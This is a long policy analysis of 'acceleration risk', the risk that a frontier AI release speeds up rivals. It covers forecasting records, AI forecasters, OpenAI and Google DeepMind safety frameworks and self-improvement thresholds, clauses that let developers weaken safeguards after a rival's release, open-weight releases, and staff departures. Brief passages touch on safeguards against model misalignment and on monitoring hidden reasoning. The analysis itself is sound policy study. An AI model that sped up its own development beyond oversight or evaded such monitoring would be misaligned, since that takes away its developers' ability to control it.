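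Forecasters did better on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts made early that year by 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and the result was 80.9%. Their largest error on a benchmark was for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62% and the best model scored 82%.

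The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, growth at the upper end of what forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue affects how much a rival can spend on its next model, so this error matters more than the one on Cybench when assessing whether a release speeds up rivals.

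Underestimates of AI progress were still common in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

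Some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo, one of the four people credited with OpenAI's acceleration forecasting, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. So a developer can't correct its panel's answers just by assuming that everything will happen sooner than the panel predicts.

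Most of this record concerns what AI systems can do. An acceleration forecast is mainly about what managers, investors and governments will do, which forecasters have predicted less accurately. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, whose technical predictions held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

### AI forecasters

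Until recently, a developer that wanted 48 careful conditional forecasts would have had to pay a panel of people for weeks of work, but AI systems may now be able to do much of it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on questions from Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135, which was better than the 0.149 an earlier study recorded for a human crowd on different questions. The models still did significantly worse than expert forecasters.

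A year later that gap had almost closed. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On a yes-or-no question that resolves to yes, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

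The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result on another benchmark, where systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

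ForecastBench scores may also be a poor guide to how well forecasters can inform release decisions, because some of the questions come from prediction platforms and forecasters can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of the forecasters with enough results, 442 had scored worse than the price they were shown and none had reliably beaten it. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but a confidential question about a rival's response to an unannounced model has no market price.

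The savings could still be large. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price and speed, the 48 predictions would cost $384 and take about four hours if made one after another. A developer could repeat the exercise whenever its plans changed. If it ran the forecasting system on its own computers, it would not have to send confidential facts outside the company.

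But Alexander warns that AI forecasters have been shown to work mainly on ordinary questions about the next year or so. When two of them put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, Alexander doubted that they could answer such an unusual question well. How a rival will respond to a new frontier model is a less unusual question, and a developer could test an AI forecaster on past launches, provided the system had not already learned what happened.

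### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's release, and reported higher scores than GPT-4's on most of the tests it used. It opened the model to the public in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, almost exactly a year after GPT-4. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, and the largest version performed at a similar level to GPT-4.

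So GPT-4's closest rivals took nine to 12 months to match it, depending on whether an announcement counts. But they matched the original model, not the improved version OpenAI released in November 2023.

Those months show only what happened after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, not what the release caused. In the worked example, a rival with a fixed schedule and a rival that responds to the release both match the model in month 12 if the developer releases today. Their timing differs only if the developer waits, so a developer that releases today and sees a rival catch up in 12 months can't tell which kind of rival it was.

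Rivals also had other reasons to hurry, since ChatGPT had already set off a race before GPT-4 came out. Google and Anthropic would probably both have trained much larger models in 2023 even if they had never seen GPT-4.

Forecasts made before these launches may not be a reliable baseline for measuring their effect, because forecasters were already underestimating AI progress before ChatGPT. In the summer of 2022, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 50.3%, while forecasters commissioned a year earlier had predicted 12.7%. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release, and AI then progressed faster than most of them expected. The release may have sped up progress, but the participants could also have underestimated AI as the earlier forecasters had.

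Rivals' own records would be better evidence. If Google approved the budget and schedule for Gemini before March 2023 and never changed them, GPT-4's launch could not have had much effect on Gemini's release date. If managers moved the schedule up in the weeks after the launch and gave GPT-4 as the reason, the difference between the two schedules would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect. Companies rarely publish such documents, though former employees sometimes describe them and courts can order their disclosure.

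OpenAI could also have made its forecasts easier to check by publishing its panel's estimate of when a rival would match GPT-4 after a March launch. Anyone could then compare that estimate with what Google and Anthropic did. The forecast for a September launch would still be untestable, but readers would know how well the forecasters had understood OpenAI's rivals.

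## 2023 to 2026: what system cards and safety frameworks ask instead

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) does not discuss how releasing GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, might affect other AI developers. It covers many other dangers, including imitated voices, emotional reliance on the model, hacking and biological weapons. Its section on effects on society mentions changes to the economy and faster scientific progress.

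By then OpenAI was using a safety framework to choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework nine months after GPT-4, to track and guard against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, from companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A company can write and follow such a policy without considering how its competitors will react.

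The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains no assessment of how a release affects rivals' pace or testing. Neither do the September 2025 and April 2026 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

A few passages come close to addressing whether a release speeds up rivals. In September 2025 Google DeepMind noted that a model skilled at AI research "may incentivize greater (and therefore higher risk) deployment of models", but did not explain whether it meant its own deployment or everyone's. In April 2026 it referred instead to "structural risks", which people in AI policy often use to mean harms arising from competition and similar conditions. It did not define the term or describe a test. OpenAI came closest. In a clause on when it may lower its own safeguards, it said it wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", one of the harms it had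 included in acceleration risk in 2023.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It had dropped this warning by September.

The cards for individual models mostly apply these frameworks. OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the second version of its framework, fell below the "High" level in every category. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against Google DeepMind's levels. OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" because it introduced no frontier capabilities that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models lacked. OpenAI also called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and reported that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. A rival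 deciding whether to pay for a larger training run would find this information useful, even if the model posed no new danger to the public.

| Date | Document | Closest question to acceleration risk |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | Whether a model can act alone or improve itself |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Whether a model reaches set levels in machine learning research |
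| August 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o card | Whether the model can do AI research tasks |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Whether a model could greatly speed up AI progress, and whether other developers adopt similar protections |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 card | Whether the model is more dangerous than existing ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Whether a model can speed up AI research, and when a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards |
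| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card | Whether either model reaches "High" in self-improvement |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Whether a model has sped up AI progress, and how well others protect similar models |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | The same, with a mention of structural risks |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon report | Whether the model reaches the framework's levels |

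### Whether a model can speed up AI research

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test for a different kind of acceleration, in which AI models do some of the work of AI research. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks could then appear faster than it can identify and control them. It sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement.

A model reaches "High" if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines as either being an agent that does research better than any human scientist or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies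 about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

Google DeepMind also has two levels, and it changed both of them in September 2025.

| Company and date | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equivalent to a strong research engineer assisting every researcher | Research better than any human scientist's, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model can speed up AI progress, or has done so, to about twice the rate of 2020–2024 | It can automate the whole research process at a competitive cost |
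| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | It can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

The changes to the lower level make it harder to apply. In February, Google DeepMind gave doubling as an example of a substantial acceleration. From September it gave no figure, so its staff have to judge how much acceleration counts. The February version also covered a model that could speed up research but had not yet done so. The later wording applies only after someone has used the model that way, although the company also sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a level is near.

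Google DeepMind can use information about its own research to decide whether a model has reached these levels, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort than it does into using AI for machine learning research. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do for skilled users, but it makes the measurement depend on facts about Google's internal productivity that outsiders can't see.

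OpenAI's higher level has drawn similar complaints. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the threshold would be crossed too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That estimate follows if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress. At twice the old pace, the figure the essay attributes to Anthropic, seven months would produce 14 months of progress.

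The essay also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of models or explain how to compare generations. Self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 card for which OpenAI reported no outside evaluator. The essay proposes that an independent body measure models' time horizons, a metric used by METR, and that development stop when the time horizon passes two months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

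These tests are still far better documented than OpenAI's acceleration forecasts for GPT-4. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI reported that the model solved 63% of the coding problems from its research interviews on the first try, and 95% given 100 tries. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts at machine learning engineering tasks from METR. METR had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for a week and estimated its time horizon at around 30 minutes. Readers can dispute these tests and compare the scores with those of later models.

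The companies' responses to a high score concern other developers only as rivals who might steal the model and use it to speed up. The specific measure OpenAI requires at its High level for self-improvement is stronger security. Google DeepMind also recommends stronger security, because anyone who obtained such a model could use it to build more powerful ones. Neither framework includes an estimate of how much a competitor would speed up by watching a lawful release or buying access to the model.

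Google DeepMind now also reviews the case for safety before wide internal use of a model able to do advanced AI research, as well as before a launch. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that such internal use can be dangerous. OpenAI's framework goes less far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model rated High only in self-improvement would not trigger them.

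### What happens after a rival's release

Both companies do consider rivals when deciding how strong their own safeguards should be. They reason from marginal risk, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

OpenAI's clause covers a case in which another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it can make the change only if:

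- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim

For example, suppose a competitor releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and its refusals are easy to get around. OpenAI might let users ask its own model a wider range of biology questions, or spend less on checking who they are. It would have to announce the change and show that its model was still better protected than the competitor's.

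Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. When it reviews a model that someone could misuse, it can consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. If so, its own release probably adds little risk. It does not promise to announce when it relies on this argument, or to stay ahead of the other developer. It can also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. However, its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards on models that can speed up AI research does not include rivals' models.

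Google DeepMind also changed its rule for security during 2025. In February, it said it might recommend less security for a model that was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, it changed the comparison to publicly available models that "have weaker security applied", so recommending less security no longer required some sign that similar models had been harmless.

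Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable clause in 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

All three companies accept that one developer's release can change another developer's safeguards. But the clauses cover only what a company should do after a rival's release, and none requires a company to consider how its own release might affect a rival's safeguards. The first developer to release a dangerous capability has no rival to compare itself with, but every later developer will compare its safeguards with the ones the first developer chose.

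### Whether safeguards could ratchet downwards

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the new framework came out. The main objection to such clauses is that developers could weaken their safeguards in turn, each citing the previous developer's weaker protections.

OpenAI's condition is that it will remain more protective than the developer it is responding to, which limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 90%, 80% and 70% of dangerous requests, and all three adopt this condition. The two more careful developers could drop to 71% and still be ahead of the third. The third could not use the rule, because both of its rivals are more careful. Average protection would fall from 80% to about 71% and then stop falling. But if a new developer released a similar model that blocked only 40% of dangerous requests, all three could go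 down to 41%.

The condition therefore prevents an endless spiral but lets the least careful developer set the standard. Google DeepMind's rule on security is looser because it lets a company match or exceed a rival.

OpenAI also promises not to increase the overall risk meaningfully, which might stop it from going anywhere near 41%. But small increases can add up. Suppose that after a careless release the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and that each other developer would add 0.05 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. A company could reasonably call that insignificant, but if ten relaxed their safeguards for that reason, the chance would rise to 1.5%. Each would need a forecast of what the others were likely to do next, like the one OpenAI commissioned in 2023.

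OpenAI's conditions also leave a gap. They apply when the company adjusts the level of safeguards it requires. But when OpenAI describes separately how it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it lists the baseline risk from other companies' models as an ordinary consideration. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews each launch, could therefore give weight to a rival's weak protections without any public announcement. The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse it.

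Google DeepMind (2025) defends its approach by describing security as a collective action problem, arguing that one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others do not take them. This makes sense because a government that wants to steal a powerful model will go after the least protected one, so a single well-guarded company may achieve little at great expense. Google DeepMind concludes that all leading developers should strengthen their security together, and it recommends security levels for the whole field.

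The same argument can make a company wait for others to be careful first, which is the problem Askell and colleagues described in 2019. A public promise to keep strong safeguards whatever others do would give rivals more confidence to be careful too. A promise that lapses when a rival is careless would give them less confidence, although it may be easier to keep.

### Open-weight releases

These comparisons matter more when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't take them back or monitor how people use them. Under OpenAI's framework, such a release can require a new assessment even if the company has already offered the model through its API. When OpenAI plans to release weights, it may also train the model further on dangerous tasks before testing it, since anyone who downloads the model could do the same.

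OpenAI used this approach in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Its staff trained the larger one to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that even this version fell short of the High level. They also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. They concluded it would not, because existing open models came close to this version on most of the tests.

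This is the closest thing in OpenAI's recent documents to an assessment of acceleration risk, because it measures how much a release improves on the best model that anyone can already download. A developer could extend the method to competition by comparing a new open model with existing ones on coding, mathematics and cost. If the new model were much better, smaller companies could build on it immediately, and larger ones would have to justify their higher prices to customers.

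But OpenAI asked the question about biological danger, and the answer can be quite different for competition. An open model might be no better at biology than its predecessors and still run on much cheaper computers. Releasing it would add little to the risk of a biological attack but put a lot more pressure on rivals' prices. Testing what open models can do at one moment also can't show whether other developers will release their next model sooner.

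Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion over open weights. Its framework lets it accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't list those benefits or risks, so the company could consider the effect on competitors or leave it out.

### How GPT-4o could pass and still spur rivals

GPT-4o is an example of how a model can put pressure on other companies without raising concern on any of these three matters. OpenAI rated the model's autonomy, including its ability to improve itself, as low. The company based its approval on its own tests and safeguards, so it didn't need to argue that a rival had been more careless. It also kept the weights private.

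GPT-4o was also no better than GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous leading model, on English text and code, but it cost half as much through the API. A competitor hoping to win OpenAI's customers would have to cut its own price or offer something better. GPT-4o could also answer speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person does in conversation, and anyone could appreciate that without reading a benchmark score. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had warned that a quiet launch was least likely to limit acceleration when new abilities were accessible in this way.

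None of this proves that GPT-4o sped up rivals, who may have been planning voice products and price cuts anyway. To assess this, OpenAI would have needed to estimate how much sooner rivals would act because of the model. It would also have needed to do so before publishing the system card, since it had already released the text version of GPT-4o by then.

Publishing a safety assessment can add to competitive pressure. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and said it was sharing this to be open with the public and security experts. The warning gives them time to prepare their defences. But competitors can also infer from it that this level of capability is probably within reach, so it has a demonstration effect even without a product launch. OpenAI's framework requires it to publish test results for major releases, but has no step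 for weighing what rivals will learn from them.

### Laws and outside scorecards

Since 2025, developers have also had to consider government rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

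Neither list includes the effect of a release on competitors. That effect would be hard to fit under the Californian definition, because a rival that shortens its testing causes no injury at that moment, and any later disaster would involve the rival's model. But the European code expects developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, so a company could include racing among them.

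In August 2025, METR published an example framework that developers can use as a starting point for following these rules (METR, 2025). It drew mainly on the European code, and METR added material from SB 53 in November. METR warns that the template may not comply fully with either and does not consider it the state of the art. Developers using the template begin by identifying risks and dividing them into tiers, and they could add acceleration risk at that stage.

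Outside scorecards give developers little additional incentive to assess whether their releases speed up rivals. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, graded AI companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It did not give a separate grade for how a company's releases affect its competitors.

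## Why published assessments became rare

No developer appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't assess how its releases affect rivals. OpenAI ended its account of the GPT-4 forecasts by saying it was working on more reliable estimates of acceleration. It does not seem to have published any since, and it never announced that it had stopped working on them. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what companies and their staff have said about other matters.

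A good explanation has to cover both OpenAI, which published one assessment and then stopped, and the other leading developers, which seem never to have published any. It also depends on whether companies stopped making these assessments or only stopped publishing them. A company that thought the question unimportant wouldn't make them at all, while one that disliked the answer might keep making them privately.

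### Frameworks built around a single model

The GPT-4o system card begins with the deployment rule from OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Under this rule, a risk that OpenAI did not score could not delay a launch.

Acceleration risk is hard to score in this way because it depends on the rivals as well as the model. The same chatbot could set off a rush in 2022 and pass unnoticed in 2026. The effect of safeguards is also harder to measure. OpenAI can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, test it again and record a lower score. If it plans a quieter launch to reduce acceleration risk, it has no test to repeat and can only ask for a new forecast, which nobody can fully check afterwards.

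A company could still set a threshold. For example, it could promise to reconsider any launch that its forecasters expect to bring a main rival's next model forward by more than two months. Choosing two months would be a judgement, but so is the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI uses to define its highest level for AI research.

The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI adopted its framework in December 2023, and the GPT-4o card, published in August 2024, had no section on acceleration. The explanation also fits the other companies, whose frameworks have a similar design. But the GPT-4o card discussed several topics that had no score, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, so OpenAI could have added a paragraph on racing too. The lack of a requirement to write about acceleration doesn't explain why no company chose to do so.

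### The case for gradual release

A company might also stop assessing acceleration because it believes releasing models early makes the world safer. Sam Altman made this argument for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023.

Altman started from the claim that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. If a company releases successively more powerful systems, people can experience their benefits and faults while the stakes are still fairly low. Governments have time to write rules, and the economy can adjust. The company also learns from each release, which matters because, in his view, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A company that developed its models in secret might have only one chance to get the most dangerous release right.

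On this view, delaying a release can itself make it less safe. Suppose a lab's private models improve steadily and it releases one every six months. The public has to adjust to six months of progress with each release. If the lab holds one back for another six months but keeps training, the public eventually has to adjust to a year of progress at once. A manager who reasons this way could conclude that following a forecaster's advice to wait would make the next release riskier.

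There is some evidence that OpenAI followed this policy. Miles Brundage, who with Askell had co-written the 2019 paper on cooperation, was the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness until October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that there was no large gap between the capabilities labs had and those the public could use.

But OpenAI published Altman's essay less than a month before the GPT-4 system card, so it already held this view when it reported the acceleration forecasts. Altman also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could at some point outweigh the benefits of deployment, and said OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. To recognize that point, OpenAI would need to estimate how its releases were affecting the race, so the argument for gradual release gave it a reason to continue the assessments.

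The blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). Alexander mainly complained that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they bring forward the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Over the previous year, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031. By that forecast, safety researchers would have eight years to prepare instead of 20, although Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted.

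Alexander also argued that OpenAI was not practising the gradualism it described. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4, though nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

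Alexander then reconstructed some better arguments that people at OpenAI might have had in mind, including one about when a lab should use its lead. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of its careless rivals. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years to study chatbots. They should learn more if the lab instead slows down just before dangerous systems arrive, because they would spend those two years studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

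Another argument is that if labs find the most efficient training methods now, later progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and easy to notice. If they hold back, a future AI could discover those methods itself and improve very suddenly. A third possibility is that faster progress now would cause an early, frightening accident while governments still had time to respond.

All of these arguments assume that using up time now will gain more valuable time later. Alexander doubted this, mainly because no lab had kept its lead. DeepMind had lost its early advantage to OpenAI, and other companies had built comparable language models within "a few months" of OpenAI's. Cottier found a somewhat longer gap for GPT-3, which DeepMind took seven months to match privately, but that is still far short of two years. Safety researchers also told Alexander that existing models already gave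 them more than enough to study. One said that the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

The argument that small steps help people adapt is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how quickly one step should follow another. A lab could release every improvement promptly and still train new models more slowly. The argument is also a weak explanation for OpenAI's silence, because OpenAI made it before the silence began.

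### Whether one more release still matters

By the spring of 2023 the main developers were already racing. A manager could reasonably have thought that ChatGPT had already sped up rivals and that further releases would change little. Amodei came close to this view that year when he said Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more than anything else. If this view were right, rivals would keep to their existing plans whenever a new model came out.

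They did not do so in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, and its app became the most popular free app in Apple's store. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes Altman's response on X, in which he praised what DeepSeek had achieved for the price, called it invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases," meaning bring them forward.

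This is unusually direct evidence because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which coined the term "acceleration risk", said publicly that a rival's launch would change the company's release dates. He did not name the releases or say how much sooner they would come, and he may have wanted to reassure customers and investors. He also said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

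If OpenAI released models earlier without speeding up its research, it may have shortened the time between finishing a model and launching it, when companies do much of their final safety testing. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped any tests after R1, and some of the models may have just been waiting for a launch date. But a developer that measured acceleration only by the pace of research would have missed any shortening of the time before launch.

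Later that year, Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors and gained users quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that this pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red". But a company under pressure can't always release sooner. In May 2026 Google promised to ship Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, then missed that date and another in mid-July.

Releases can also influence norms without changing anyone's schedule. Brundage, a senior adviser at OpenAI, still believed in 2024, 19 months after GPT-4, that individual releases had wider effects. He wrote that every product deployment on the way to more capable AI mattered, partly because of its influence on norms.

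Managers may still have believed that one more release made no difference to how fast rivals progressed. If so, they could have published that forecast, which would have reassured the public and had no downside for them.

### The price of waiting and of publishing the advice

A company that follows a forecast recommending delay loses sales while it waits. Kokotajlo, one of the four people credited with OpenAI's acceleration forecasting, described a similar trade-off in security to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He said AI companies could make their models much harder to steal, for example by keeping research teams from sharing information with one another, but had largely decided against this because it would slow them down relative to their rivals.

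Embarrassment might explain why a company would hide advice to wait, while what it would lose by waiting explains only why it doesn't follow the advice. OpenAI disclosed its forecasters' predictions, and critics of the GPT-4 launch used the disclosure against it. They would have had much less to complain about if OpenAI had commissioned no forecast or had kept the result private. Anthropic had a similar experience in the Claude 3 dispute, when people accused it of abandoning a restraint it had never promised in writing.

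OpenAI's leaders were sensitive to criticism on this subject. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. *Decoding Intentions*, the paper in question, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Staff who saw this might have hesitated to write another public section on whether OpenAI was speeding up its rivals, although none has said so.

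Review before publication may also have discouraged published assessments. Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving OpenAI, explaining that the company had become so prominent, and people there reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic Brundage considered important. But Brundage had helped write the company's publication rules, thought some limits were reasonable, and did not say that OpenAI had blocked acceleration forecasts.

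Another of the four, Sarah Shoker, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that companies keep their rules on military use vague and change them often to preserve their leaders' "optionality", the freedom to decide later. The same motive could lead companies to say little about a launch, because once a developer has published an indicator and the result that would persuade it to wait, outsiders can check whether it waited. Shoker was writing only about military policy, so applying the argument to launches is an inference.

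Embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not stop companies from publishing forecasts that suited them. A developer whose panel expected that delaying a release would achieve nothing would have good reason to announce it, but none has. Companies may expect that if they publish a convenient forecast one year, people will notice their silence the next. Or they may no longer commission the forecasts.

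### The forecasters' departures

At least three of the four people credited with acceleration forecasting have left OpenAI. Kokotajlo joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Cullen O'Keefe appears to have resigned the same month after more than four years on the governance team, according to a LinkedIn profile cited in Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*. O'Keefe now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, *Cullen O’Keefe*). Shoker led the Geopolitics Team for about three years, joined two other teams and left in June 2025.

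Alan Hickey may still work at OpenAI. LLMpeople's *Alan Hickey*, an online directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, lists Hickey on a team there that covers cybersecurity policy and competition between states. The directory is a weak source, but its description of the team's work resembles the international part of the 2023 work.

OpenAI also closed AGI Readiness, the group most likely to have continued this work. The group advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Brundage led it, and had previously led the Policy Research team. The two teams started OpenAI's programme of outside testing and drove its first several system cards. When Brundage left, the economists moved under the company's chief economist and the other staff joined different teams. Brundage was arranging for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, a team Josh Achiam was building.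 A colleague who had worked on frontier policy left soon afterwards and cited the closure as one reason.

These departures were part of a wider loss of safety staff at OpenAI. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, and that the others had been "individually giving up" as OpenAI focused on products. Achiam and the head of safety systems also left in 2026, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

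| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI adopts a framework with no assessment of rivals' reactions |
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo and, apparently, O'Keefe leave |
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o card with no acceleration section |
| October 2024 | Brundage leaves and AGI Readiness closes |
| June 2025 | Shoker leaves |

The timing is evidence against departures as the original cause. OpenAI left acceleration out of its framework four months before any of the four is known to have left, and Shoker and Brundage still worked there when OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card. The same change could also have led to the departures, since people who care about racing are more likely to leave a company that has stopped assessing it.

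Losing these people may still help to explain why the practice never came back. Forecasting a rival's response is specialised work, and OpenAI called its method experimental. Someone had to remember which indicators had been useful and argue for repeating the exercise. But OpenAI had recruited the forecasters for their track records and could recruit others. It has also continued to hire policy staff. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, would lead a new team on frontier policy and internal governance. Departures at OpenAI also can't explain why Google and Anthropic never published an assessment.

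### Concern about rivals becomes trade secrecy

Developers still worried about helping their rivals, but they increasingly responded by keeping secrets. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's design. In September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. A rival that could read the full reasoning could train its own model to imitate it. Hiding the reasoning did not prevent all imitation, since the researchers in Shanghai still used o1's answers.

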